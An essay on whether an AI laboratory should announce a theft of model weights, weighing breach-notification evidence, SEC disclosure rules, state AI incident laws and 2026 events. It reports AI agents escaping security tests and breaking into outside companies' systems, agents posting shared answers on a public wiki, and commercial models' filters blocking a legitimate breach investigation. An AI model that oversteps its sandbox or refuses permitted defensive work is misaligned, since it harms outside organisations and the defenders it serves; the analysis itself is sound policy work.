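The example also shows that the news could easily make no difference to a clinic's decision. A clinic that had put the risk at 9 per cent should have replaced the server already, and one that had put it at 1 per cent would need a much larger rise in its estimate to justify replacing it. A clinic should hardly change its estimate if the thief is an intelligence service that wants the model for spying on governments. Leaving out who probably has the model may be sensible for the reasons given earlier, but it makes the warning less useful to a clinic.

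OpenAI's experience suggests that even specific warnings can fail. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company on June 27 to suspicious activity by its AI agents, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. If a company with a large security team can make that mistake about its own network, a water utility may well ignore a press release about another organization's network.

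### What breach letters did for identity theft

There is better evidence on whether notices protect people from another crime, identity theft. In 2003, American states began requiring companies to tell people when somebody might have obtained their personal data. By the end of 2009, 45 states had such laws. A person who received a notice could close an account, or freeze their credit so that a thief could not borrow money in their name.

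Because states adopted disclosure laws in different years, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, could compare states that had a law with states that did not have one at the same time. They used complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. They report that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1 per cent.

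The estimated reduction has changed between drafts. Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, described an early draft, with data up to 2007, that found a reduction of 2 per cent. In a later working version, Romanosky and colleagues put it at 5.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8. That version sets out the method in full and gives reasons for caution.

It measured all reported identity theft, because the complaints did not record which cases came from breaches. If breaches cause at most 30 per cent of identity theft, the upper figure in the working version, then a 5.7 per cent fall in the total means that breach-related theft fell by at least

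5.7 ÷ 30 = 19 per cent.

That estimate is surprisingly large given how few people seem to have acted on the letters. In one survey, 44 per cent of identity theft victims ignored the letters. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10 per cent of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring. Companies may have reduced identity theft by improving their security to avoid sending such letters, or the estimate may be too high. The researchers had data only on laws and complaints, so they could not separate the effect of people's precautions from that of better security.

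The benefit may also fade. The study found a significant reduction, of about 3 per cent, one year after a law took effect, but no clear effect after six or 18 months. It suggests that people may have become used to the notices. Stricter laws did no better than weaker ones.

*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether data breach notification laws work "far from settled". In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari objects that earlier scholars treated the laws as if they only informed consumers, when the laws also differ in which authorities a company must tell and who can enforce them.

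A breach letter goes to a particular person whose data is missing, and that person can freeze their credit cheaply. A stolen model threatens nobody in particular, and protecting against it may mean replacing a server, which is expensive. I therefore expect a smaller share of readers to act on the announcement of a stolen model than on a breach letter, although each hospital that did act could protect thousands of patients. Romanosky and colleagues also cite evidence that very few letters specified which data had been lost, so a laboratory that wants a response should tell people exactly what to do.

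The study still helps with the wider question because its estimated reduction in identity theft is a net figure. If the notices had also drawn criminals to companies that had admitted a breach, some of that harm would have shown up as extra identity theft and made the reduction smaller.

### Did the Hugging Face disclosure make others check?

A public warning might also lead other companies to check their own records and find something they had missed. The summer of 2026 is a good test of this, because several laboratories disclosed similar incidents within weeks. Those incidents all involved AI models that broke into outside systems during security tests, not stolen weights.

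| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by AI agents of unknown origin |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible |
| July 30 | Anthropic disclosed three incidents |
| August 5 | Meta confirmed one |
| September 18 | Google confirmed three |

Only one of these announcements is well documented as a cause of the next.

OpenAI found its problem largely by itself. On July 17, after learning of the break-in, it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about one of its tests, with no apparent connection to Hugging Face. On July 20, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI would presumably have called Hugging Face about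 those credentials even without the public post. The post may have helped the two companies realise sooner that they were investigating the same break-in, and it probably made it harder for OpenAI to stay silent. In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) said it was sharing early findings to help defenders understand what had happened.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives OpenAI's announcement as the reason for the company's review. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and had identified all three incidents by the day after it started. The earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had been in the company's records for about three months. On July 27 Anthropic notified the three organisations whose systems its models had entered. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

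This is also the best evidence that a dated event can justify downtime. Anthropic knew in general terms that its models were good at hacking, but it had not reviewed these records. It was searching them two days after a competitor announced a real incident, and it stopped all its cyber tests the same day it found signs of a problem.

Meta and Google probably learned of their incidents through private messages from Irregular, the company that had run the tests involved and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Irregular had also run tests for Anthropic, which told the company on July 27 what it had found. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying that it notified the relevant laboratories in late July. OpenAI also disclosed a further incident based on Irregular's investigation. Google says it detected its own incidents in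 July, but it isn't clear whether that was before or after Irregular's message.

Reporters then played a large part in making the incidents public. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) dates Meta's confirmation to August 5, and Fortune (2026) credits the news site The Information with the first report. Google confirmed its May incidents only after the Wall Street Journal wrote about them. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it had no need to make an announcement because its safety checks had worked. It had told the three affected businesses.

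So OpenAI's public disclosure led to one documented search, and that search probably led to private warnings that reached the others. OpenAI might have achieved the same by telephoning Anthropic, since there are only a few leading laboratories, but it had no particular reason to think that Anthropic needed the call. OpenAI's models had escaped by exploiting an unknown flaw, whereas Anthropic's had used an internet connection that nobody knew was open. The announcement prompted a useful search for a problem with a different cause, which a warning sent to only a few recipients might not have done.

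After a weight theft, other laboratories, and suppliers that the victim had not thought to warn, could search their records for signs of the same thief. This would mostly help companies that keep good records and employ people who can read them. A clinic with one part-time technician has far fewer records to search.

### Who would a private notice miss?

Anthropic has already had to choose which defenders should hear first about a dangerous capability, and its choices show who might be left out after a theft. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, it released Mythos Preview only to "a small group of organizations" that secure important software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

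Privately warning important software makers is sensible, because a single repair can protect millions of users. A clinic benefits when the maker of its operating system fixes a flaw, even if the clinic itself was never warned. But it still has to install the update, and many organisations had not done so when WannaCry struck. A private notice to software makers doesn't give the clinic a reason to hurry.

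Such lists can also leave out large and obvious targets. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July break-in with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. OpenAI added the company to its programme giving trusted defenders fuller access to its models only after the attack. If one of the best-known sites in AI was missing from that programme, a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used piece of code could easily be missing from a list of people to notify about a theft.

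A laboratory also cannot always predict who the victims will be. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a program that its model had published ran on 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security company that the model had not targeted and had no information about. Anthropic could notify that company afterwards because it had a record of the model's actions. It would have no such record for a stolen copy, so it could not work out whom to warn as the attacks spread.

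On August 21, more than four months after starting Glasswing, Anthropic widened access by making Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, available in its Claude Security product. It said the model would soon be available in partners' security tools too. It also launched a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software and said it planned to expand its programme for verifying defenders.

The fund could reach volunteers whom the original scheme missed, and a business that already buys a partner's security tools might benefit without applying. Organisations that buy no such tools would still be left out. The best open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If a laboratory took that long to widen a private notice about a theft, small defenders might not hear about it until the stolen model was little better than the ones any criminal could download.

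Even with a timely warning, small defenders might lack the equipment to respond. In the comments under the Hugging Face disclosure, one reader asked whether smaller organisations could analyse such an attack without a rack of expensive chips. Another replied that a few small machines would be enough to run the same model. Even if that is right, a small organisation would need to have the machines set up before the attack, and it is unlikely to do that unless someone gives it a convincing reason.

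## Could the theft be kept secret?

The objection to announcing the theft assumes that attackers won't hear about it if the laboratory says nothing. If the news would come out anyway, the laboratory is choosing between announcing it now and having it leak later. In that case, only the harm that a leak would not have caused counts against announcing.

Suppose that announcing the theft today would do 100 units of harm by alerting attackers, that a secret theft has a 70 per cent chance of leaking, and that a leak would do as much harm as the announcement. The expected harm of silence is then 70, so announcing adds 30. A late leak might do less harm, because by then the laboratory has closed the route the thief used and freely available models have begun to catch up. If it does half as much, the expected harm of silence is 35 and announcing adds 65. But a leak can also do more harm, since the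 laboratory doesn't choose what is in it, and a leaked investigation report might explain how the thief got in. If a leak does 150 units of harm, the expected harm of silence is 105, and announcing is slightly safer even if no defender uses the warning.

These figures are invented. The real ones would depend mostly on who knows about the theft and what they want.

### Who could reveal it?

The laboratory has the least control over the thief. The Shadow Brokers revealed their own theft because they were offering the tools for sale. Anybody selling a model has to tell possible buyers, who may talk to the police or a reporter. If the laboratory's shares are publicly traded, the thief could also bet that the price will fall and then release the news. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warns that attackers and employees can profit by trading before a breach becomes public.

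A government that wants the model for itself has no motive to tell others about the theft, and perhaps only a few dozen of its officials would know about it. So a leak is most likely when the thief is a criminal who wants to sell the model, which is also when an announcement is most likely to help buyers.

The laboratory's own staff will know too. FireEye put more than 100 people on its investigation. Suppose that each person who knows has a 0.2 per cent chance of revealing the theft in any month, independently of the others. The chance that 100 people keep the secret for six months is

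0.998⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30.

| People who know | Chance the theft is still secret after six months |
|---|---|
| 20 | 79% |
| 100 | 30% |
| 500 | Less than 1% |

Private notice could easily bring the number of people who know to 500. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to around 40 organisations, according to Fortune (2026). If a laboratory warned that many organisations about a theft and ten people at each heard, 400 more people would know. The 0.2 per cent figure is a guess, and it is probably too high for people with security clearances. But each private warning makes the secret harder to keep, so a laboratory that starts with private notice should have a public statement ready.

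It should also be careful where it keeps the draft. The early leak about Mythos came from draft blog posts. MediaPost reports that the same lapse exposed nearly 3,000 items and that Anthropic blamed human error.

Outsiders can also find evidence that a laboratory has missed or not disclosed. On September 4, 2026, a group called the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki, written by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used the site to share answers during a research task. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OpenAI then confirmed the incident. A theft of model weights would leave fewer public traces, unless somebody posted the files or sold access to a suspiciously capable model.

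Reporters revealed OpenAI's 2023 breach and the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. A prosecution can also reveal a theft, because courts publish charges and pleas. The case against Peter Williams made the Trenchant thefts public about a year after the company learned that a foreign broker had its code.

A year is much longer than the few months a stolen model may stay ahead of free ones. Some incidents also go unnoticed. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside company's system in January. Muncaster reports that Anthropic's first search, which covered 141,000 records of tests, had missed the case. Anthropic later searched 481 million records and found no other cases.

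These cases are known only because the secrets eventually came out. Nobody can count the thefts that laboratories or governments have kept hidden, so the known cases probably make secrecy look harder than it is.

### When does hiding something make it more attractive?

Bostrom argues that an adversary who discovers that someone is trying to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable and put more effort into it. His example is Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, tried to ban it, although Bostrom calls the book rather dull.

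The *Spycatcher* case differs from a hidden theft in two ways. Thatcher tried to suppress the book publicly, which drew attention to it from the start, whereas a laboratory that says nothing attracts no attention until somebody finds out. People who became curious about *Spycatcher* could also get a copy, but someone who becomes curious about a stolen model still has to find the thief.

Bostrom's point about value also depends on how much attackers already knew. Laboratories openly restrict access to some models because they consider them dangerous. OpenAI did so in 2019 with GPT-2, which it feared people would use to write convincing fake text, and Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview. If such a model were stolen, an attacker who discovered the cover-up would learn little about its value. The attacker would learn more if nobody outside the laboratory had heard of the model, or if it was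 an older one that attackers had assumed was worthless.

Secrecy is most likely to backfire when the laboratory has to do something visible to maintain it. Suppose somebody posts files on an obscure site and claims they are a famous laboratory's model weights. Most readers would suspect a fake. If the laboratory's lawyers then demand that the site remove the files, anyone who sees the demand has good reason to think they are genuine. The laboratory may still be right to send the demand, since it cannot recall copies once they are downloaded, but after that it gains little by refusing to confirm the theft.

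A discovered cover-up also gives the press a second story, about who knew and why they kept quiet. The theft could then get more coverage than if the laboratory had simply announced it, especially if the laboratory had denied it. Bostrom gives no figure for how often suppression backfires, and his claim is about clumsy attempts. A single book is weak evidence for a general rule, particularly because successfully suppressed books don't become well known.

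A company can lose trust when a secret comes out, though the loss is hard to measure. In September 2026 the Financial Times revealed that Anthropic had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The next day a British member of parliament, Liam Byrne, said that the reports raised "serious questions". Muncaster adds that Anthropic announced an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one day after the story, though the timing may be a coincidence. The dispute was about testing, not theft, but the newspaper rather than Anthropic decided when the company had to answer criticism.

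If a laboratory hid the theft for months and people found out, they would have less reason to believe what it said afterwards. That would matter if the laboratory needed to persuade a hospital to take its booking system offline, or to assure the public that the thief had not taken a more dangerous model.

### What a listed company has to disclose

A laboratory whose shares trade on an American exchange may not be allowed to keep the theft secret. In 2023 the SEC adopted Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form American companies use to report important events between their regular reports. Item 1.05 requires a company that suffers a "material" cybersecurity incident to publicly describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business.

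Under a test taken from court decisions, an incident is material if a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider it important in an investment decision. The SEC refused to set a dollar threshold because a theft of information can matter before anyone can estimate its cost. Damage to a company's reputation or its ability to compete may be enough to make an incident material.

The company must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, and it must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. A laboratory could therefore spend some time finding out whether the intruder had copied any weights, but it couldn't wait for a complete account. The SEC says a company may know enough to decide once an incident affects its "crown jewels", even if the investigation is unfinished. Putting off the board committee meeting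 that would make the decision counts as unreasonable delay.

The rule also has an exception for dangerous disclosures. The company can delay filing if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and tells the SEC so in writing. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a further 60 days is available for national security alone. That makes

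30 + 30 + 60 = 120 days,

after which only the SEC can grant more time.

A laboratory that thinks an announcement would help terrorists or hostile governments can therefore argue this to an official with the power to act on it, but it would have to do so quickly. One law firm told the SEC that it doubted the government would produce a written decision within four business days, since agencies rarely gave written instructions under similar provisions in state breach laws.

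### How the SEC answered the fear of helping attackers

The SEC received more than 150 letters about its proposal, and many raised the same objections as people who oppose announcing a weight theft. Some warned that a filing would tip off an intruder who was still inside the network. Others feared that news of a weakness would attract attackers who hadn't known about it, either to the company or to other businesses with the same weakness, especially if many companies shared the supplier responsible.

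The SEC dropped its proposed requirements that companies disclose whether they had fixed the problem, whether the incident was continuing and whether the intruder had compromised any data. Companies also do not have to give technical information so detailed that it would hinder their response or repairs.

But the SEC refused to let companies hide the existence of an ongoing material incident. It accepted that a filing might tip off attackers but decided that investors' need for timely information justified the risk. It added that some companies were already disclosing incidents before they had fully dealt with them.

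The SEC's decision is a precedent for accepting the risk that disclosure attracts attackers, but weak evidence that the risk is small. The SEC cited evidence that late disclosure distorts share prices, and did not estimate how many attackers a filing would attract. It was also weighing the interests of investors. A government responding to the theft of a model that could help make biological weapons would have much more to weigh, both for and against disclosure.

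The rule remains controversial. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) lists responses to a petition to rescind Item 1.05, including letters from the National Association of Manufacturers and from a group of consumer and privacy organisations.

### How the rule applies to Anthropic

Item 1.05 now covers Anthropic, unless the SEC has since granted that petition. The Delaware corporation filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. The offer price valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

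Much of that value presumably depends on having models that competitors can't copy, so the theft of a leading model's weights would almost certainly be material. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors that governments or insiders could gain access to information about its models. The warning covered people who might take jobs under false identities and employees who might be pressured to share data. After that warning, the company could hardly treat an actual theft as unimportant. It would have a better case for silence if the thief had taken only an old model the company was about to retire.

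A vague filing might not satisfy the SEC's disclosure rule. In *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies*, the law firm Gibson Dunn reads the SEC's commentary as suggesting that a company may have to disclose sensitive information that is a significant part of what makes the incident material. After a weight theft, the stolen weights would be the main reason for filing, so Anthropic would probably have to mention them.

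A filing under Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K is for investors, so the laboratory would not have to include advice for clinics. It could discuss lost revenue and possible lawsuits without disclosing that the model finds flaws in hospital software. Attackers would then learn that the laboratory could be breached and that someone had stolen a copy of the model, while small defenders would learn nothing they could use to protect themselves. Once a laboratory has to file, adding practical guidance for the public reveals little more to attackers.

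The rule lets a company privately warn similar companies and the government before the filing, as soon as it discovers an incident, provided that this doesn't slow its decision about whether the incident is material. But under a separate rule, Regulation FD, a company that gives important secret information to an investor must also make it public, with limited exceptions. Anthropic describes the holders of one class of its shares as mainly "strategic business partners". If those partners include companies that host its models, the firms Anthropic most needs to warn may also be investors, so it should work out in advance which exception it would use.

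None of this applies to a laboratory with no duty to report to the SEC. OpenAI was privately owned at the time of its 2023 breach, so Item 1.05 would not have required it to tell the public.

### Reports that go only to governments

American state AI safety laws mostly don't fill that gap. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define in the same way. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the four types of incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth type involves a model that deceives its developer, which doesn't describe a human thief copying files.

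A laboratory that discovered a theft before anyone had been hurt would therefore probably owe these states no report. Arnold and Llerena want lawmakers to include model theft among the events developers must report even without harm. Under the present definition, the duty to report would begin after the best time for a warning had passed. It might never begin, because the laboratory can't see what people do with a stolen copy and may not connect an attack with it.

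Even when a report is due, it need contain little more than the date and a short summary, and it goes to the government, so it is a form of private notice. A separate federal law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, is explicit about confidentiality. It provides for companies in certain critical sectors to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours. Other federal agencies can see the reports, but CISA can publish the information only in anonymous form. The SEC considered whether this conflicted with its own rule and concluded that it did not, because the reports to CISA help the government respond, while the SEC's rule is meant to inform investors. A listed company can't use a confidential report to the government as a reason not to file publicly.

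The EU's AI Office will also receive information from developers. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act lets European authorities share confidential information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. European authorities might then tell an American agency about a theft while American clinics still knew nothing about it.

Arnold and Llerena think that governments should have the power to pass information to vulnerable companies and the public where appropriate. They accept that information hazards are a real concern, but note that in the days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, academics, critics and employees of competing laboratories publicly questioned how hard the test environment had been to escape and how quickly OpenAI had noticed. Most of them worked outside government and would never have seen a confidential report.

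## Can defenders be warned without being told what happened?

A government that receives a confidential report can also pass on a warning without giving its reasons. The NSA did this on December 2, 2026, after AI companies privately told the government about discoveries that affected the security of some encryption in use. The agency urged operators of national security systems to replace their encryption faster, but it did not name the companies, the kinds of encryption or the methods of attack.

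Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of the internet relies on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two methods whose safety depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers would take far too long to solve. A large enough quantum computer could solve them. Governments and companies were therefore already moving to "post-quantum" methods, which use different problems, and the NSA wanted them to move faster.

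Because nobody had reported a theft, the case tests only whether officials can reveal that a capability exists, one of the four messages in a theft announcement, while withholding the details. It can't show how attackers would react to news that someone has a stolen copy of a model or that a laboratory could be breached. A vague warning is also riskier with encryption in one respect, because someone who hears that a weakness exists might find it independently, whereas stolen weights can't be worked out by reasoning alone.

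### From rumour to official warning

Rumours had been circulating for at least a week. In late November Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote that AI laboratories were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells", according to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. He expected one theoretical result soon and said it would not endanger systems in use. But he had also heard of more serious breaks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026).

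Twenty-one cryptographers set up the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which offers advice on "how to disclose a break". On November 29 an Anthropic engineer posted a link to its website. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that the post had more than 1.9 million views by midday, and that some readers took it as a hint that Anthropic was about to announce something. The engineer replied that the group was independent and that he had not meant to hint at anything.

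Anthropic did publish four papers the next day, on lattices, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The main result was a quantum attack that beats known methods only when the keys are far larger than anyone uses. Freedom Bunker's *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026) reports that CIRG judged the attack to need "vastly more computation" than the best earlier ones, and for two days that seemed to settle the matter.

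The NSA's warning reopened this question. The agency described the new discoveries, together with quantum computing, as a "significant threat". In a calmer joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected encryption. A few hours later, eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, backed the government's advice.

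Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had been briefed. "Yes, it's a big deal. No, we can't give you all the details yet," he wrote, according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026). He added that the researchers had given the industry time to act before any techniques became public.

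Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve cryptography, fell on the rumours before Anthropic's papers appeared. Tangermann (2026) reports in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* that Cloudflare's shares rose by more than 10 per cent after the warning and Anthropic's by more than 5 per cent. He attributes the gains to the scare, but technology shares had just been through a sell-off and may have been recovering anyway.

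### Who found what?

Officials said on the record only that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The NSA did not say whether the discoveries went beyond what was already public (Sabin, 2026, *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*).

The rest comes from the press and commentators. In a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, an unnamed US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one in Anthropic's papers, but would not say which companies had made it. thezvi attributes unpublished discoveries to both OpenAI and Anthropic. That is plausible, since both companies signed the industry statement, but neither of the government's statements named them.

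Withholding the names did not stop people from guessing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* linked the warning to Anthropic's papers, which is probably wrong if the unnamed official was right. Similarly, if a government warned that somebody had stolen "a leading American model", people would guess whose it was, and customers might abandon a company whose model had not been stolen.

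### Does it help attackers to know that a weakness exists?

In public, cryptographers mainly argued about how serious the discoveries were and how much the laboratories should publish. Their positions are still relevant to whether the news alone, without the details, helps attackers.

Withholding the methods made sense only if the companies thought other people would take longer to find them without publication. The companies also accepted the risk of revealing that there was something to find. People have more reason to search when they know someone has already succeeded, and AI has made searching easier. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken about a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, a standard encryption method. Two researchers then spent nearly a month checking the result, according to Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation*.

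On November 20, Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan and a member of CIRG, argued for more openness. He wanted laboratories to let academics use their strongest models and to publish failed attacks as well as successful ones. He said that uncertainty about what AI could do against widely used encryption "does real damage", partly because it could push people to abandon sound methods. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, another CIRG member, said that using AI to look for weaknesses "is a must", so that defenders find them before adversaries do. If many people are already looking for weaknesses, the news that somebody found one makes less difference.

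A sceptic would expect the news to help nobody. Before the NSA's warning, Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, wrote that no attack using ordinary computers would break RSA or elliptic curves at the key sizes people use. If he is right, attackers who look for one because of the warning will waste their time.

Readers could still infer something about how serious the discoveries were, because the NSA rarely issues a warning like this one. Filippo Valsorda, a software developer who works on cryptography, told the Wall Street Journal that it was "not business as usual". Edoardo Persichetti, who has done research in the field, told Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that it was "quite rare". Foreign intelligence services employ people who can draw the same conclusion.

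### How the advice gave hints

The NSA also had to tell people what to move to, which gave readers a clue about what was weak. Nic Carter, a venture capitalist, pointed out that the agency still recommended lattice-based methods. According to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), he saw two possible explanations. Either a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to attack the problems behind RSA and elliptic curves, or the NSA was worried about the claimed lattice breakthrough.

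Prince then told people to assume the worst about anything that used RSA or elliptic curves. The next day, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. An attacker could combine these facts to narrow the search beyond "some cryptography currently in use". Experts probably learned little from this, because they would already have suspected RSA and elliptic curves. They would have learned more if the advice had pointed to something obscure.

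A smaller leak came from Charles Hoskinson, who had seen Anthropic's lattice result before publication. He wanted to be able to prove this later without revealing the paper's title, so he posted a hash of the title, which is a short code computed from the text. Nobody can work out the text from the code alone, but anyone can test a guess, because the same text always produces the same code. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Michael DeBono used two AI models to generate plausible titles until one matched. The title revealed the kind of attack and its target several hours before Anthropic published.

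A laboratory that announces a theft without naming the model has a similar problem. It may have only five or six models worth stealing. If it then delays a launch or retires a model early, outsiders can probably guess which model was stolen.

### What defenders did next

Google and Mozilla acted within a day, but this is weak evidence that a vague public warning works. Google had been preparing for years and in March had recommended finishing the move to post-quantum methods by 2029. As a signatory of the industry statement, it may also have known more than the public did. Cloudflare reported on December 1 that post-quantum encryption already protected 73 per cent of the human traffic reaching its network, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. That share was already growing, so any estimate of the warning's effect on it will have to account for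 the earlier growth rate.

Some defenders had acted on the rumours alone. In the week before the NSA spoke, the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency, doubled the team that protects its core software. Developers working on Zcash, another cryptocurrency, called for retiring an older part of their system faster. These may prove sensible precautions or the needless moves that Peikert feared.

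The NSA gave practical instructions, such as listing every place where a system uses encryption and planning to replace hardware that can't be updated. It told operators to isolate and monitor systems they could not fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Those instructions were for national security systems. The joint statement was for everyone, but it contained no timelines, technical requirements or details of the affected encryption, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) points out. In Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor warned that organisations with few resources might struggle to move fast enough.

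Small defenders, such as a clinic, may still benefit through ordinary updates to the browsers and cloud services they use. No such update can make a stolen model harmless, so the clinic would have to do more on its own in response to a vague warning about one.

A more specific disclosure in July got a clearer response. Anthropic named HAWK, an experimental digital-signature method, as the target of an attack that its model had helped develop. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US government's standards process the next day. They knew exactly what was wrong, and nobody had to replace a working system, so the case shows that details are valuable when disclosing them does little harm.

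### Rumour and contradictory advice

Both government statements could be true, though they seemed to conflict. An adversary can collect encrypted messages now and read them years later if it finds a way to break the encryption. A military secret may still matter in ten years, so its owner should hurry even if nobody can break into a bank this week. Each statement could have explained this in one sentence without revealing anything about the weakness.

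Anthropic's papers made the advice harder to follow. The NSA was telling people to adopt lattice-based standards two days after newspapers had reported an attack on the mathematics behind them. A manager could reasonably have decided to wait. Daniele Micciancio, a cryptographer at the University of California San Diego, explained that this would be a mistake because it would leave companies on older methods such as RSA, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. Peikert said Anthropic had found no improved attack on the standards themselves.

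Press coverage ranged from alarm to reassurance. Tangermann's headline said AI laboratories had broken major encryption protocols, but the article said no company had publicly announced such a breakthrough. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move quickly. Elon Musk warned the public early on December 3 and said the next day that there was "no immediate risk".

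The silence also made hoaxes harder to ignore. On December 4 Martin Shkreli, a former drug company executive, claimed that somebody had a proof which, if real, would mean that ordinary computers could break RSA efficiently. Mark Chen of OpenAI felt he had to deny it, according to thezvi. Denials can give away a secret, because a laboratory that denies the theft of three of its models but declines to comment on a fourth strongly suggests that the fourth was stolen.

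### Four ways to word a theft announcement

A laboratory could withhold facts about a theft in several ways, and each leaves different people without the information they need.

| Wording | Messages it suppresses | Defenders it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Name the capability but not the theft | A copy is outside; the laboratory was breachable; how the breach happened | Hosting companies that could look for the files; customers and suppliers that should replace keys; managers who need a dated event |
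| Name the theft but not the route | How the breach happened | Companies with the same weakness |
| Give protective steps first and the facts later | At first, all four, except for what the steps imply | Anyone who won't act without a reason |
| Set a date for full disclosure | Whatever the first statement omits, until that date | Anyone who can't prepare in time |

**The laboratory could name the capability but not the theft.** It might say, "Attackers may soon have AI that finds flaws in hospital software within hours. Install updates now." If it described the same ability at the model's launch, neither attackers nor hospitals learn anything new from the warning. This wording is also the hardest to maintain, because once a reporter asks whether somebody has stolen a model, the laboratory must lie, confirm the theft or give a suspicious "no comment".

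The laboratory can announce the theft without saying how it happened. FireEye did roughly this in 2020 and published protective measures with the news. Such an announcement gives a clinic's technician a reason to demand action, and customers and suppliers a reason to replace their keys. It also reveals that the laboratory could be breached, but gives attackers no method to copy. The laboratory can privately warn companies likely to have the same weakness, although it may miss some. It can also leave out an ability that nobody has described in public, as long as defenders can still tell whether the danger is hacking or something else.

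One option is to give defenders protective steps first and the facts later. This works well when the steps solve the problem by themselves. In October an AI scan found a flaw that could crash Bitcoin's main software, and the developers released a fix before disclosing the flaw. It works less well when people need persuading to act. For example, many machines still lacked Microsoft's patch when WannaCry struck.

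Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 clinics a week would follow unexplained instructions, but 1,500 would follow them if they knew about a theft. After four weeks of withholding the facts, 2,000 clinics would have acted instead of 6,000. Withholding the facts does much less harm if it lasts only the few days a laboratory needs to shut the intruder out, warn its suppliers and check what the thief took. A listed company may soon have to disclose the theft in a public filing anyway.

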